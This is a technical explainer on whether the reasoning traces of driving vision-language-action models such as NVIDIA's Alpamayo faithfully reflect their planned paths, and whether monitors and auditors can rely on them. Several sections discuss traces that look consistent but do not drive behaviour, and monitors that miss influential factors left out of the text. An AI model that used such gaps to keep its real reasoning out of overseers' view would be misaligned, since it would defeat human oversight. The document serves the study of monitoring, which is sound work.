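# Reasoning traces of driving vision-language-action models as a monitoring signal

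## How a reasoning driving model produces an explanation and a path

A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and data on a car's recent motion and outputs a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Some driving VLAs also generate text about the scene and the manoeuvre, for example "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. NVIDIA, whose Alpamayo models feature in much of the research, calls it a chain of causation. The planner is the part of a driving system that determines where the car goes, and in the systems described here it is usually the whole VLA.

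Older self-driving software used separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers designed the data that passed between them. An investigator could open the list of detected objects and check whether a pedestrian was on it. End-to-end networks, which map sensor data to motion in one jointly trained system, have no such list. A reasoning trace seems to offer a replacement in plain English. How one network produces both the text and the path partly determines whether a safety monitor or an accident investigator can treat the trace as evidence of what the planner is doing.

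### One planning step in an Alpamayo model

NVIDIA described the design of its reasoning driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and later released a version for others to download. Suppose a car running this model is following another vehicle down a city street when that vehicle starts to brake.

NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists the input as four frames from each of four cameras, two facing forward and one to each side, and 16 recent positions of the car. The frames cover 0.4 seconds. An encoder shrinks the images and converts them into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. The car's past motion also becomes tokens.

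All of these go into the backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason with 8.2 billion parameters. Like any language model, it generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. For the braking vehicle, it would generate a sentence such as "Slow down to keep a safe distance from the lead vehicle, which is braking". NVIDIA trained the backbone on sentences that name a driving decision from a fixed list and its visible causes.

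A smaller network then generates the path. This "action expert" has 2.3 billion parameters and uses flow matching, a technique closely related to the diffusion methods behind image generators. It refines random noise, in ten steps by default, into 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the acceleration and curvature for a tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion turn these pairs into 64 waypoints that cover 6.4 seconds. For instance, the speed at each step is the previous speed plus 0.1 seconds times the acceleration. If the car is moving at 10 metres per second and the action expert outputs a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the gap between waypoints shrinks from about a metre to about 36 centimetres, so the path shows the braking regardless of what the written explanation says.

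At every refinement step, the action expert uses the backbone's stored internal state for the whole sequence, which covers the images, the past motion and the trace. The image tokens also contain the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, so the action expert could slow the car for them even if the trace contributed nothing. The trace could also matter a great deal, and the architecture alone doesn't determine which happens.

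The action expert receives the backbone's internal vectors at the positions of the printed words, not the words themselves. The backbone computed those vectors while attending to the images, so they can carry information about the scene that the words leave out. A person or program reading only the words may therefore miss information that the action expert receives.

### Three ways to connect text and path

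Other driving VLAs connect the explanation and the path differently. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them and describes how the text feeds into the path in each.

AutoVLA uses the same network to produce its reasoning and its path. Its backbone is Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, with added action tokens that each represent a short vehicle movement. The model generates a structured chain of thought and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, so each action token is conditioned on the text before it. The images are also in the sequence, so here too the path can depend on them directly, without going through the written reasoning.

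ORION (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects its language model to its path planner through a single vector. The language model takes compressed features from six cameras and generates answers to a series of questions about the scene and the right manoeuvre, followed by a special token. The internal vector at that token's position is called the planning token, and *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) gives its size as 4,096 numbers. It must carry both what the question-and-answer text contributes to the path and what the network has drawn directly from the images. A generative planner converts this vector into candidate paths of six time steps over three seconds. A navigation command, which the language model never receives, then selects one of the candidates, so part of the choice of path happens after the text is generated.

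Alpamayo ties the path to the explanation less closely than AutoVLA does, but through more of the model's internal state than ORION does, because its action expert has access to the internal state at every text and image position at once.

In some models, the reasoning text is not connected to the path planner. Manalu and colleagues considered testing OmniDrive, another driving model that generates text, but left it out because its planning head does not take the reasoning as input. Such a model produces the text and the path separately from shared features. The text may still describe the path correctly, but changing the text cannot change the path, so any agreement between them is at best a correlation. When the two are connected, the text may affect the path, and researchers have to find out by experiment how much.

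### Terms used in training and testing

Developers usually train these models in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives recorded scenes, each with a reference trace and the path the human driver took, and training raises the probability that it produces both. NVIDIA acknowledged in *Alpamayo-R1* that a model trained by this kind of imitation may name causes that are not in the scene, and that the training does not explicitly penalise a trace that contradicts the accompanying path.

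Reinforcement learning (RL) works on the model's own outputs instead. NVIDIA uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model produces a group of complete outputs for the same scene and a scoring procedure gives each of them a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If four attempts at the lead-vehicle scene receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the relative scores are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Training gives the better attempts more weight, while a penalty term keeps the model close to its SFT version. NVIDIA's reward sums another AI model's grade for the trace, a term for the quality of the path, and a consistency reward for agreement between the trace and the path.

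To compare a sentence with a list of coordinates, a program needs a vocabulary that can describe both. Meta-actions, which are coarse names for manoeuvres, provide one, though how coarse they are varies between sources. In *Alpamayo-R1* they are momentary changes of motion, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", which a rule-based program assigns to a trajectory ten times a second. A lane change to the left is labelled "steer left", then briefly "steer right" as the car straightens up, then "go straight". In NVIDIA's newest model, meta-actions are whole decisions, such as yielding, stopping or changing lanes.

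The usual measure of distance between two trajectories is the average displacement error (ADE). For waypoints $p_i$ on one path and $q_i$ on the other,

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i - q_i\rVert$$

in metres. Developers normally compare the model's path with the human driver's. A common variant, minADE₆, samples six paths and counts only the closest, which is generous, because a car can follow only one. Manalu and colleagues put ADE to a different use and compared two paths from the same model, before and after a change to its text. In either use the number hides direction. A path that runs one metre ahead of another along the lane has the same ADE as a path one metre to its left, and only the second may scrape a parked car.

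These measurements come from open-loop or closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the model outputs a path for a recorded scene and the evaluator compares it with the recording, but the path doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the model's path and renders what the cameras would then capture. The model uses these images to output its next path, so small errors can build up. NVIDIA gives the example of a car changing lanes, where an open-loop replay may keep the neighbouring vehicle on its recorded course even though a real driver would react. Closed-loop tests can share this flaw, as in the simulations for *Alpamayo-R1*, where the other vehicles and pedestrians also followed their recorded movements.

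NVIDIA reported gains from traces on recorded scenes and in simulation. On difficult recorded scenes, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached a minADE₆ of 0.868 metres when trained on traces and paths, against 0.994 metres when trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model with traces left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These results are decent evidence that training with traces improves driving, but they do not establish that a particular sentence in a trace accounts for the path beside it. A model could learn better visual features by learning to explain, then plan directly from those features.

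### The Alpamayo versions

Most findings in later sections concern specific releases, and the names are confusing. NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 "Alpamayo 1" in January 2026 and now also calls it "Alpamayo 1 Nano". The name Alpamayo-R1 still appears in the research paper and on the download page.

Manalu and colleagues state that the R1 weights had supervised training only and that Alpamayo 1.5 added reinforcement learning (RL). NVIDIA's documents support this. The R1 model card does not mention RL, but NVIDIA's code repository, *Alpamayo 1*, states that the released 10-billion-parameter model has not had RL post-training. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes the successor as "RL post-trained". The third generation also had RL, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) gives its size and training data.

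| Version | Weights released | Parameters | RL post-training | Traces in training data | Text outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (formerly R1) | 3 December 2025 | 10 billion | No | 700,000 | Traces |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19 March 2026 | 10 billion | Yes | 3 million | Traces, answers to questions |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 4 August 2026 | 34 billion | Yes | About 3.7 million | Traces, answers, meta-actions, training labels |

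The *Alpamayo-R1* paper credits RL with a 37% improvement in the consistency of reasoning and action, but the R1 weights that outsiders downloaded and tested were not trained with RL. The paper's experiments also used two front cameras, and some of the models were much smaller than the released one. The 37% figure appears again on the model card for Alpamayo 1.5, next to a leftover drafting note, "update the number when have 10B model", so it should not be taken as a measurement of Alpamayo 1.5.

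Comparisons between the two 10-billion-parameter releases also call for caution, because the model cards list differences beyond post-training, the only difference Manalu and colleagues report. Alpamayo 1.5 has a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and its training data include public driving datasets and more than four times as many traces as Alpamayo 1's. (NVIDIA's later summary sheet, *LLM Info* (2026), gives 3 million traces for both models, which conflicts with the card for Alpamayo 1.) If the traces of Alpamayo 1.5 relate differently to its paths, RL post-training is a plausible reason but not the only possible one.

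Less is known about the traces of Alpamayo 2 Super. In NVIDIA's sample code, a single call returns a trajectory and its trace, as in the earlier models. Meta-actions come from a separate call that generates another trace, so they could differ from the path simply because they were generated separately. The model can also label recorded clips with explanations for use as training data. By default, it receives the car's future path as an input for this task, so theTlabels are explanations after the fact, even though they read just like traces.

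On NVIDIA's benchmark for driving reasoning, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. The benchmark compares the models' text with reference labels. NVIDIA's launch material does not report how often Alpamayo 2 Super's traces match its trajectories.

NVIDIA describes the released models as teachers that run in data centres, from which developers distil smaller models for production cars. Results for Alpamayo 1.5 apply to the teacher, so a distilled student would need its own tests.

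### A monitor in the car and an auditor outside it

One possible user of a trace is a monitor, a separate program that checks the planner's outputs while the car drives and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback such as a controlled stop. It has to finish each check within a planning cycle, before the car has gone far along the new path. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds from input to path in road tests of its research model. The released Alpamayo 1 needs 704 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, or 155 with the optimised software that accompanies z-lab's *Alpamayo R1 10B*. The monitor's checks add to that time. It has time to parse a sentence, classify a trajectory and compare the two. Repeatedly running a model this large to find out what the path would have been with a different sentence would take several cycles.

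An auditor is a person or body that examines the model or its logs before deployment or after an event, and has hours to do so, while the monitor has milliseconds. With the weights and the stored inputs, an auditor can replace "slow down" with "speed up" in the trace and check whether the path changes, or erase the lead vehicle from the images and run the step again. Path generation starts from random noise, so two runs on identical inputs can give different paths. To control for this, Manalu and colleagues paired each altered run with an unaltered one from the same random seed. An auditor could not run these tests if the log held only the trace and the path.

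The makers of these models have both users in mind. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* lists "the potential for runtime safety cross-checks and monitoring", the monitor's job, among the advantages of text-based reasoning. In its summary sheet, the company says that traces make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". When it released Alpamayo 2 Super commercially, NVIDIA wrote that the model's combined outputs make decisions "easier to understand, critique and validate", and that its traces feed into the validation workflows of Halos, the company's safety system for autonomous vehicles. The academic survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also credits such models with clear advantages in interpretability, but lists the alignment of reasoning with continuous control among the unsolved problems.

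NVIDIA's most ambitious suggestion is that traces help developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. For that, the trace would have to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the path. A trace can describe the scene correctly and match the path without being faithful.

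## What would make an explanation evidence about the planner

Discussions of driving models often confuse four properties of a trace. A trace is grounded if its claims about the scene are true and visible in the model's input, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. It is useful if writing it, or training on it, improves the driving. It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the path. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness for language software. They warned that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish usefulness from faithfulness for robots, with driving as their test case.

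A trace can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a car on an empty street produces the trace "Keep lane because the road ahead is clear". The trace is grounded because the road is clear. But it is not faithful if the network only extended the car's recent motion and would have output the same path with a stalled van ahead. The trace "Slow down for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb" is plausible to an investigator who has only the log, but it is not grounded if the images show an empty pavement.

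Explanations can also be useful without being faithful. For example, learning to write about cyclists can make a model better at detecting them even if the sentence it writes doesn't affect the planned path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from NVIDIA, suggests that text may be most useful as this kind of scaffold during training.

A trace can faithfully report the planner's reason for acting and still be wrong about the road. If the network mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light, brakes for that reason and outputs "Stop for the red light", the sentence gives the real reason for braking even though there is no red light. An accident investigator would learn more from it than from a true sentence that had nothing to do with the braking.

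### Three causal structures

Whether a trace is faithful depends on what causes the path. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao and colleagues (2024) classified the possible causal structures for language models, and their scheme also applies to driving. In a causal chain, the scene determines the trace and the trace determines the path. With a common cause, the scene determines the trace and the path separately, and the trace has no effect on the path. In full connection, which combines the two, the scene affects the path both directly and through the trace.

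A model that generates its output from left to right has the mixture by default, because each new element can depend on everything before it. In Alpamayo, the path comes after the images, past motion and trace, so it can depend on all three. Training can still produce a network that behaves like a chain or a common cause. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same scheme to newer reasoning models and describes the text in a common-cause model as more like an explanation of a hidden belief than like reasoning.

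Bao and colleagues note that a common cause is hard to recognise from a model's output alone. For example, in a made-up set of 100 planning steps, the vehicle ahead is braking in 50 and the road is clear in the other 50. Three planners all write "slow down" in every braking scene and "keep speed" in every clear one.

The chain planner generates its path from the trace, which it follows 90% of the time. The common-cause planner generates its path from the images and responds correctly 90% of the time. The mixed planner uses the trace on a random half of the steps and the images on the rest, with the same 90% reliability. All three slow down in 45 of the 50 braking scenes and in 5 of the 50 clear ones, so trace and path agree on 90 of the 100 steps. An auditor then swaps "slow down" and "keep speed" in every trace and regenerates the paths.

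| Planner | Agreement with its own trace | Agreement with the reversed trace | Slows for a braking vehicle after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90% | 90% | 5 of 50 |
| Common cause | 90% | 10% | 45 of 50 |
| Mixture | 90% | 50% | 25 of 50 |

Before the reversal, the planners' logs are statistically identical, so a 90% agreement rate is not evidence for one structure over another, and collecting more logs would not help. Real models can differ in this way too. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that ORION's paths agreed with its text more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did, although only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what the text meant.

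If changing the trace changes the planned path, the trace has some influence on the planner. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that tests of this type do not show that the model relies only on the trace's text, or that the text covers all of the relevant computation.

### Foutter and colleagues' definition

Foutter and colleagues turn the causal chain into a formal definition of faithfulness. They divide the trace into three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification for the move ($z_2$) and a meta-action ($z_3$), such as "yield" combined with "lane keeping". With $o$ for the camera images and vehicle state and $a$ for the path, any model that writes its trace before its path satisfies

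$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z_1\mid o)\,\pi(z_2\mid z_1,o)\,\pi(z_3\mid z_1,z_2,o)\,\pi(a\mid z_1,z_2,z_3,o)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to an output. The observation $o$ appears in every factor, so the images can influence each stage directly. This is the mixture. Foutter and colleagues propose that a faithful model has a simpler form:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=p(z_1\mid o)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_3\mid z_2)\,p(a\mid z_3)$$

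Each stage now depends only on the one just before it, so the justification has to come from the scene description and the path from the meta-action.

To define faithfulness as a causal property, they use the do-operator from causal statistics. The expression $do(z_2=z_2')$ means that an experimenter sets the justification to a new value, whatever the model would have written there. A model is "mechanistically faithful" if, after an overwrite of any part with any replacement, the path depends only on the new text and what follows from it. For the justification, this means

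$$P\big(a\mid o,\,z_1,\,do(z_2=z_2')\big)=\sum_{z_3}p(z_3\mid z_2')\,p(a\mid z_3)$$

The left side gives the paths the model outputs after the overwrite, with the images and earlier text unchanged. The right side gives the paths that would result if the model chose a meta-action from the new justification and then planned from that meta-action alone. If the two sides match, the trace mediates the whole effect of the scene on the path. Foutter and colleagues give the example of changing "lane keeping" to "turn right". The path must then turn right, even if the images favor staying in the lane.

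Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a usable planner. The vocabulary has eight longitudinal labels and twelve lateral ones, so there are at most 96 combinations. A planner that used only the label would draw from the same set of paths for "lead obstacle following" with "lane keeping" at walking pace and at motorway speed. In practice, the text can determine the manoeuvre, but the planner has to get speed and road geometry from another source. That source can also carry information about which manoeuvre to perform, so a real planner's faithfulness is a matter of degree.

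Blocking the direct route is also difficult. *CASE* (2026), a training method for language models, stops the answer from attending directly to the instruction, but according to its own analysis, information about the instruction remains in the internal states at the positions of the reasoning text. Alpamayo would have the same problem if engineers cut off the action expert from the image tokens but still gave it the backbone's states for the reasoning text.

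### Why consistency is not enough

Overwriting traces during training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues derive a set of checks that need only the model's ordinary output. They use the example of a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane. For that scene, the five checks would ask:

- **Image and scene description:** Is there a tree across the lane, and is the next lane clear?
- **Scene description and justification:** Does a blocked lane beside a clear one support moving over?
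- **Justification and meta-action:** Is "lane change left" the manoeuvre that the justification supports?
- **Meta-action and path:** Do the waypoints cross into the left lane?
- **Justification and path:** If the justification mentions braking before the lane change, does the path slow down?

The last check skips a stage on purpose. A path could match the short label and still contradict the fuller explanation. Each check $R$ gives 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent, and the overall score multiplies them, so a single failure brings it to zero:

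$$\mathcal{F}=R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

Their proposition is that a mechanistically faithful model always scores 1 if the judge of consistency is perfect. The idea of the proof is that each stage of a chain gets its content only from the stage before, so a perfect judge will find neighbouring stages consistent. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but everything that passes between them goes through the meta-action and remains traceable.

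Consistency does not imply faithfulness, because a trace and the driving can share a common cause. If the common-cause planner in the example above became perfect at both describing scenes and driving through them, it would pass all five checks on every step, but overwriting its trace would still not change its driving. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat consistency as a filter that can remove unfaithful traces but cannot show that the remaining traces reflect the planner's computation.

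Even as a filter it needs some care, because the proof sketch assumes that each stage uses words with their ordinary meaning, which the causal definition does not require. A planner that always turned right after writing "turn left" could satisfy the equation for mediation but fail the check between meta-action and path. The car that braked for a red shop sign would fail the check between image and description, although its trace correctly gave the reason for braking. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but the cause may be a perception error or an odd use of words rather than a path that bypassed the text.

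Foutter and colleagues then train a model to estimate the five relations and use its estimates as a reward. The results are discussed with the other training experiments.

### Prediction without faithfulness

An explanation may be useful for monitoring even if it is not faithful. Suppose a model produces its trace and its path separately from the same visual features. If those features miss a pedestrian, the trace will not mention the pedestrian and the path will not account for them. The omission is then a warning sign, even though the text does not influence the car.

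Some invented numbers show how strong such a warning could be. In 1,000 planning steps with a pedestrian near the road, the shared features miss the pedestrian 20 times, and the trace omits the pedestrian each time. In 30 of the other steps, the trace omits the pedestrian because it gives only the most important cause, and the car responds properly. A monitor that flags every omission raises 50 alarms, of which 20 (40%) are real, compared with a failure rate of 2% across all steps.

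This monitor needs another source, such as a separate lidar detector, to confirm that a pedestrian is there. With that source, it could also check the path against the pedestrian's position without using the trace. The trace is useful only if it reveals the failure earlier than the path check would, for instance while the pedestrian is still so far away that a good path and a bad one look the same.

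Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) encountered the same issue with language models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They call a behaviour monitorable if a monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline does on new cases. In one of their studies, a monitor correctly identified which answers a misleading hint had changed, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the study did not show that the reasoning text helped.

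Their other study suggests the opposite. A model analysed computer code for security flaws, and the researchers found an internal direction associated with one of its stated reasoning steps. Removing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the stated step was connected to the answer. A jury of AI models then judged the analyses using the code, the trace and the correct answer. It matched the human labels only 42% of the time, when always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. A monitor can therefore fail even when the text has some connection to the computation.

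*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026) similarly argues that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but recommends keeping them for communication and monitoring.

If a trace reveals path errors only because the same faults affect both the text and the path, it would not reveal a fault in the action expert alone, since the trace would look normal while the path went wrong. The warning would also weaken if developers trained the text to mention pedestrians more reliably without improving the features that the path uses.

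In some models, the text and the path draw on different inputs. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) measured attention, the weight a network gives to earlier parts of its input, in a driving model that received its speed, past motion and navigation goal as text. In the final layer, the images got 11.5% of the attention while the model wrote its reasoning. While it wrote its path, the images got 1.8% and the text inputs got 27%. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but an experiment also suggested that the inputs differ. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, the reasoning still supported the correct turn but the path went the other way, in every sample they inspected. In ordinary driving, the reasoning and the path would usually agree, because a car that has begun to turn left is normally in a scene where a left turn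 is correct.

### Manoeuvres and objectives

Even a faithful trace may reveal little about what a planner optimises for. "Nudge left because of the parked van" gives a manoeuvre for the next few seconds and its cause, but not how little clearance the planner will leave to save time, or how hard it will brake to leave more. Training can build such trade-offs into a planner without putting them into words. For example, some developers directly reward a planner with the main score from NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, which combines safety, progress and comfort.

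The training data of Foutter and colleagues contain a field called "objective", but it holds a short navigation phrase such as "Drive straight along a residential road". The planner receives this phrase as guidance, and the trace does not include it.

A trace could in principle contain more of the planner's decision process. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training traces from a conventional rule-based planner. They include the active safety constraints and the search over candidate manoeuvres, so they record how that planner chose its path. A neural network trained to imitate both the traces and the paths won't necessarily learn the connection between them, so its traces would need the same tests as any others.

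Many traces together might reveal trade-offs that no single trace shows. An auditor could collect thousands of steps in which a pedestrian waits at the kerb and find the distance at which "yield" changes to "keep speed". If that distance shrank when the road beyond was open, the planner would appear to be trading caution for progress. The paths alone would show most of this, and more precisely, in metres and seconds. The traces would help sort the steps by reason, because a path that slows down does not reveal whether the planner slowed for the pedestrian or for the bend behind them.

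The pattern would be misleading if the traces regularly left out a factor that mattered. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, have a way to measure this for language models. They run the model many times with and without some factor and compare how often it gives a particular answer, $p_1$ with the factor and $p_0$ without. The share of those answers that the factor must have influenced is at least

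$$R=\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

In driving, the factor could be an open road beyond the crossing. If a planner goes ahead of the pedestrian in 60% of runs when the road is open and in 45% when it is blocked, then $R$ is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. If only 5% of the traces from runs where it goes ahead on an open road mention that road, the influence appears in those traces at most a fifth as often as it occurs. The auditor would have found a preference for progress by changing the scene and watching the path. Bürger and colleagues also stress that the method supports claims about a whole set of traces and cannot determine whether the factor influenced any particular run.

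A related test would be whether traces help an observer predict what the planner does in a slightly different scene. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness in language models this way. If reading "yield to the pedestrian" did not help an observer predict what the car would do with the pedestrian two metres further back, the traces would contain little information about the trade-off.

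### When a planner needs its trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) offers an argument for trusting some language-model traces more than others. It distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to reason in text from tasks on which it merely tends to. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. To carry out more dependent steps than those layers allow, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. On a hard enough task, some of the relevant reasoning must therefore appear in the text, but not necessarily all of it.

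Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, using the length of the longest computation a model can perform between one readable point and the next. They calculated upper bounds on this depth of 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined and 11,662 for the largest. Using their own version of the measure, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth has grown slowly in openly available models. In Alpamayo, the action expert adds ten refinement steps after the last word of the trace, and these count as opaque unless half-finished trajectories are considered readable.

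Experiments with language models support the link between difficulty and reliance on written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a model's reasoning and had it continue from there. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school-level maths problems, which the model found easy, and in 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. A model with extra training in reasoning was much less affected by the errors.

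Most driving seems to be fairly easy. Song and colleagues trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning text and tested them on 14 types of scenario from nuPlan, a benchmark built on real driving logs. The three-second open-loop score was 92.56 with reasoning and 92.58 without it, and the closed-loop score was 92.38 with reasoning and 92.60 without it. A version with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.92 open-loop and 92.54 closed-loop. This last result limits the comparison, because if a planner can do this well without cameras, the benchmark contains too little difficult driving to show whether reasoning is ever necessary.

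Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used harder benchmarks in *NoRD*, where much of the apparent need for reasoning text came from the training method. Their model, which generates no reasoning text, first scored 76.66 on NAVSIM, more than 12 points below models that do. Standard reinforcement learning raised the score only to 77.18. A variant that does not play down scenes with widely varying outcomes raised it to 85.62, which they describe as competitive with the best models.

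NVIDIA's gains from traces on difficult scenes suggest the opposite, but they come from comparing two training recipes, so they do not show whether the finished planner needs to write a trace before it can choose a good path.

The planner can probably do without the trace for routine steps, so a harmless-looking trace there is weak evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues give the same warning about language models on tasks that do not require written reasoning. The argument that the planner needs the trace is stronger for unusual scenes that take several steps to work out, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

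Even there, the model may need the text for only part of the problem. Bürger and colleagues tested language models on medical diagnoses they could not reach without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Similarly, a driving model might need its trace to work out that the officer's signal overrides the light, while a learned preference for keeping moving could affect how soon the car pulls out without appearing in the trace.

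## Audits of traces against the scene, in clear and degraded images

An auditor with recorded scenes and a model's outputs can check whether the objects named in a trace were present and whether the path matches the action described in the trace. Two studies from May 2026 did this for the downloadable Alpamayo-R1 weights, which had only supervised training. Both studies changed the random seed or the images and recorded the effects on the trace and path. Neither edited the trace, so both are observational with respect to its text.

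Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, 2026) ran the model three times, with different seeds, on each of 100 clips from NVIDIA's public driving dataset. They report an overall "reasoning fidelity" of 42.5%, 94 missed pedestrians, and a mean consistency of 48.3% between reasoning and action. They got all three figures from keyword searches and simple rules about motion, and the rules are much of the reason the results look so poor.

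### Objects in the scene and objects in the text

A program searched each trace for keywords in ten categories of object and ten of action. It then compared the objects with automatically generated labels for automobiles, people, trailers and trams, recorded within half a second of the prediction. The score for each trace is

$$F_{\text{entity}}=\frac{|E_{\text{trace}}\cap E_{\text{scene}}|}{|E_{\text{trace}}\cup E_{\text{relevant}}|}$$

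where $E_{\text{trace}}$ is the set of objects that the trace mentions, $E_{\text{scene}}$ the set of labelled objects, and $E_{\text{relevant}}$ the labelled objects close enough to count as relevant. Invented objects and omitted ones both lower the score.

Suppose the labels show a car ahead, a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, and the trace is "Slow down to keep a safe distance from the lead vehicle". The trace mentions one of the three, so it scores 33%, even if the car ahead is the only reason to slow down. The average score over the 282 runs with labelled obstacles was 35.3%. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the training traces focus on the causes of a decision, so a model that learned this format perfectly would still score badly.

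The other results suggest that omissions caused most of the low score. Only 25 of the 282 runs (8.9%) included a hallucinated object, and 98.1% of the lead vehicles mentioned in the traces matched the labels. That check was lenient, because any vehicle ahead, at any distance, counted as a lead vehicle if it was within four metres to either side. The match rate for mentions of crossing traffic was 75.4%.

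The 94 missed pedestrians are runs in which the labels contained a nearby person but the trace did not mention one. With three runs per clip, they could come from as few as 32 clips. "Nearby" meant within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, which includes people on the pavement and people behind the car, where the model's four cameras may not see them. Mayumu and colleagues divide the 94 by all 282 runs and do not report how many of those had a pedestrian nearby. Among the runs that did, the share with a missed pedestrian could be well above one third.

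A model may detect a pedestrian and still not mention them in its trace. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, when a stopped car was not blocking the lane, Alpamayo-R1 mentioned it in at least 98.6% of cases at long range but in only 56.9% at medium range, as the car moved to the edge of the view and was no longer relevant. The model had evidently detected the car and then left it out. When a trace omits a pedestrian, an auditor therefore has to check the path to see whether the planner accounted for that person.

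### Stated manoeuvres and measured motion

The program checked the stated action by applying thresholds to the path. "Stop" required a final speed below 0.5 metres per second. "Turn left" required a shift of more than one metre to the left. "Decelerate" required a drop in speed of more than 1.0, but the paper gives this threshold in units of acceleration, so the exact rule is unclear. By these rules, 49.6% of the stated actions matched the path. The headline figure of 42.5% has no simple meaning, because it is the average of this number and the 35.3% for objects.

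The stopping rule can fail a car that is stopping properly. A car that approaches a red light at 14 metres per second and brakes at a comfortable 1.5 metres per second squared is still moving at 4.4 metres per second when its 6.4-second path ends. The rule for slowing down can fail a car that is already crawling, because it has little speed left to lose. Nguyen and colleagues found that the Alpamayo models brake early and keep writing that the car should slow down even when it has almost stopped. Near crossing pedestrians, this reduced the measured agreement for Alpamayo-R1 to 40%. The turning rule can instead pass a car that isn't turning, because a path that follows a bend in the road also shifts sideways.

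A separate analysis of consistency, which did not use the object labels, gave the mean of 48.3%. Mayumu and colleagues report rates for four actions: 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for decelerating, and 100% for both keeping the lane and nudging sideways. All four are higher than the mean, so something else must have lowered it. They classed 160 of the 300 runs (53.3%) as having low consistency but counted only 78 mismatches. At least 82 low-scoring runs therefore had no counted mismatch, perhaps because the program found no action it could check. The paper does not explain how the program scored such runs.

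A more informative figure is the 50 mismatches in which the trace described braking or stopping but the path continued, which is at most one run in six. Some of these may be late stops, as described above, and others may be real contradictions. The perfect scores for sideways movement are also doubtful, since the paper gives no rule for nudging or keeping a lane, and Manalu and colleagues found much weaker left-right agreement in the same model. Human judgement would avoid some of these errors, and *Drive the Thoughts* provides a benchmark of 150 annotated pairs of traces and paths, though they come from Alpamayo 1.5.

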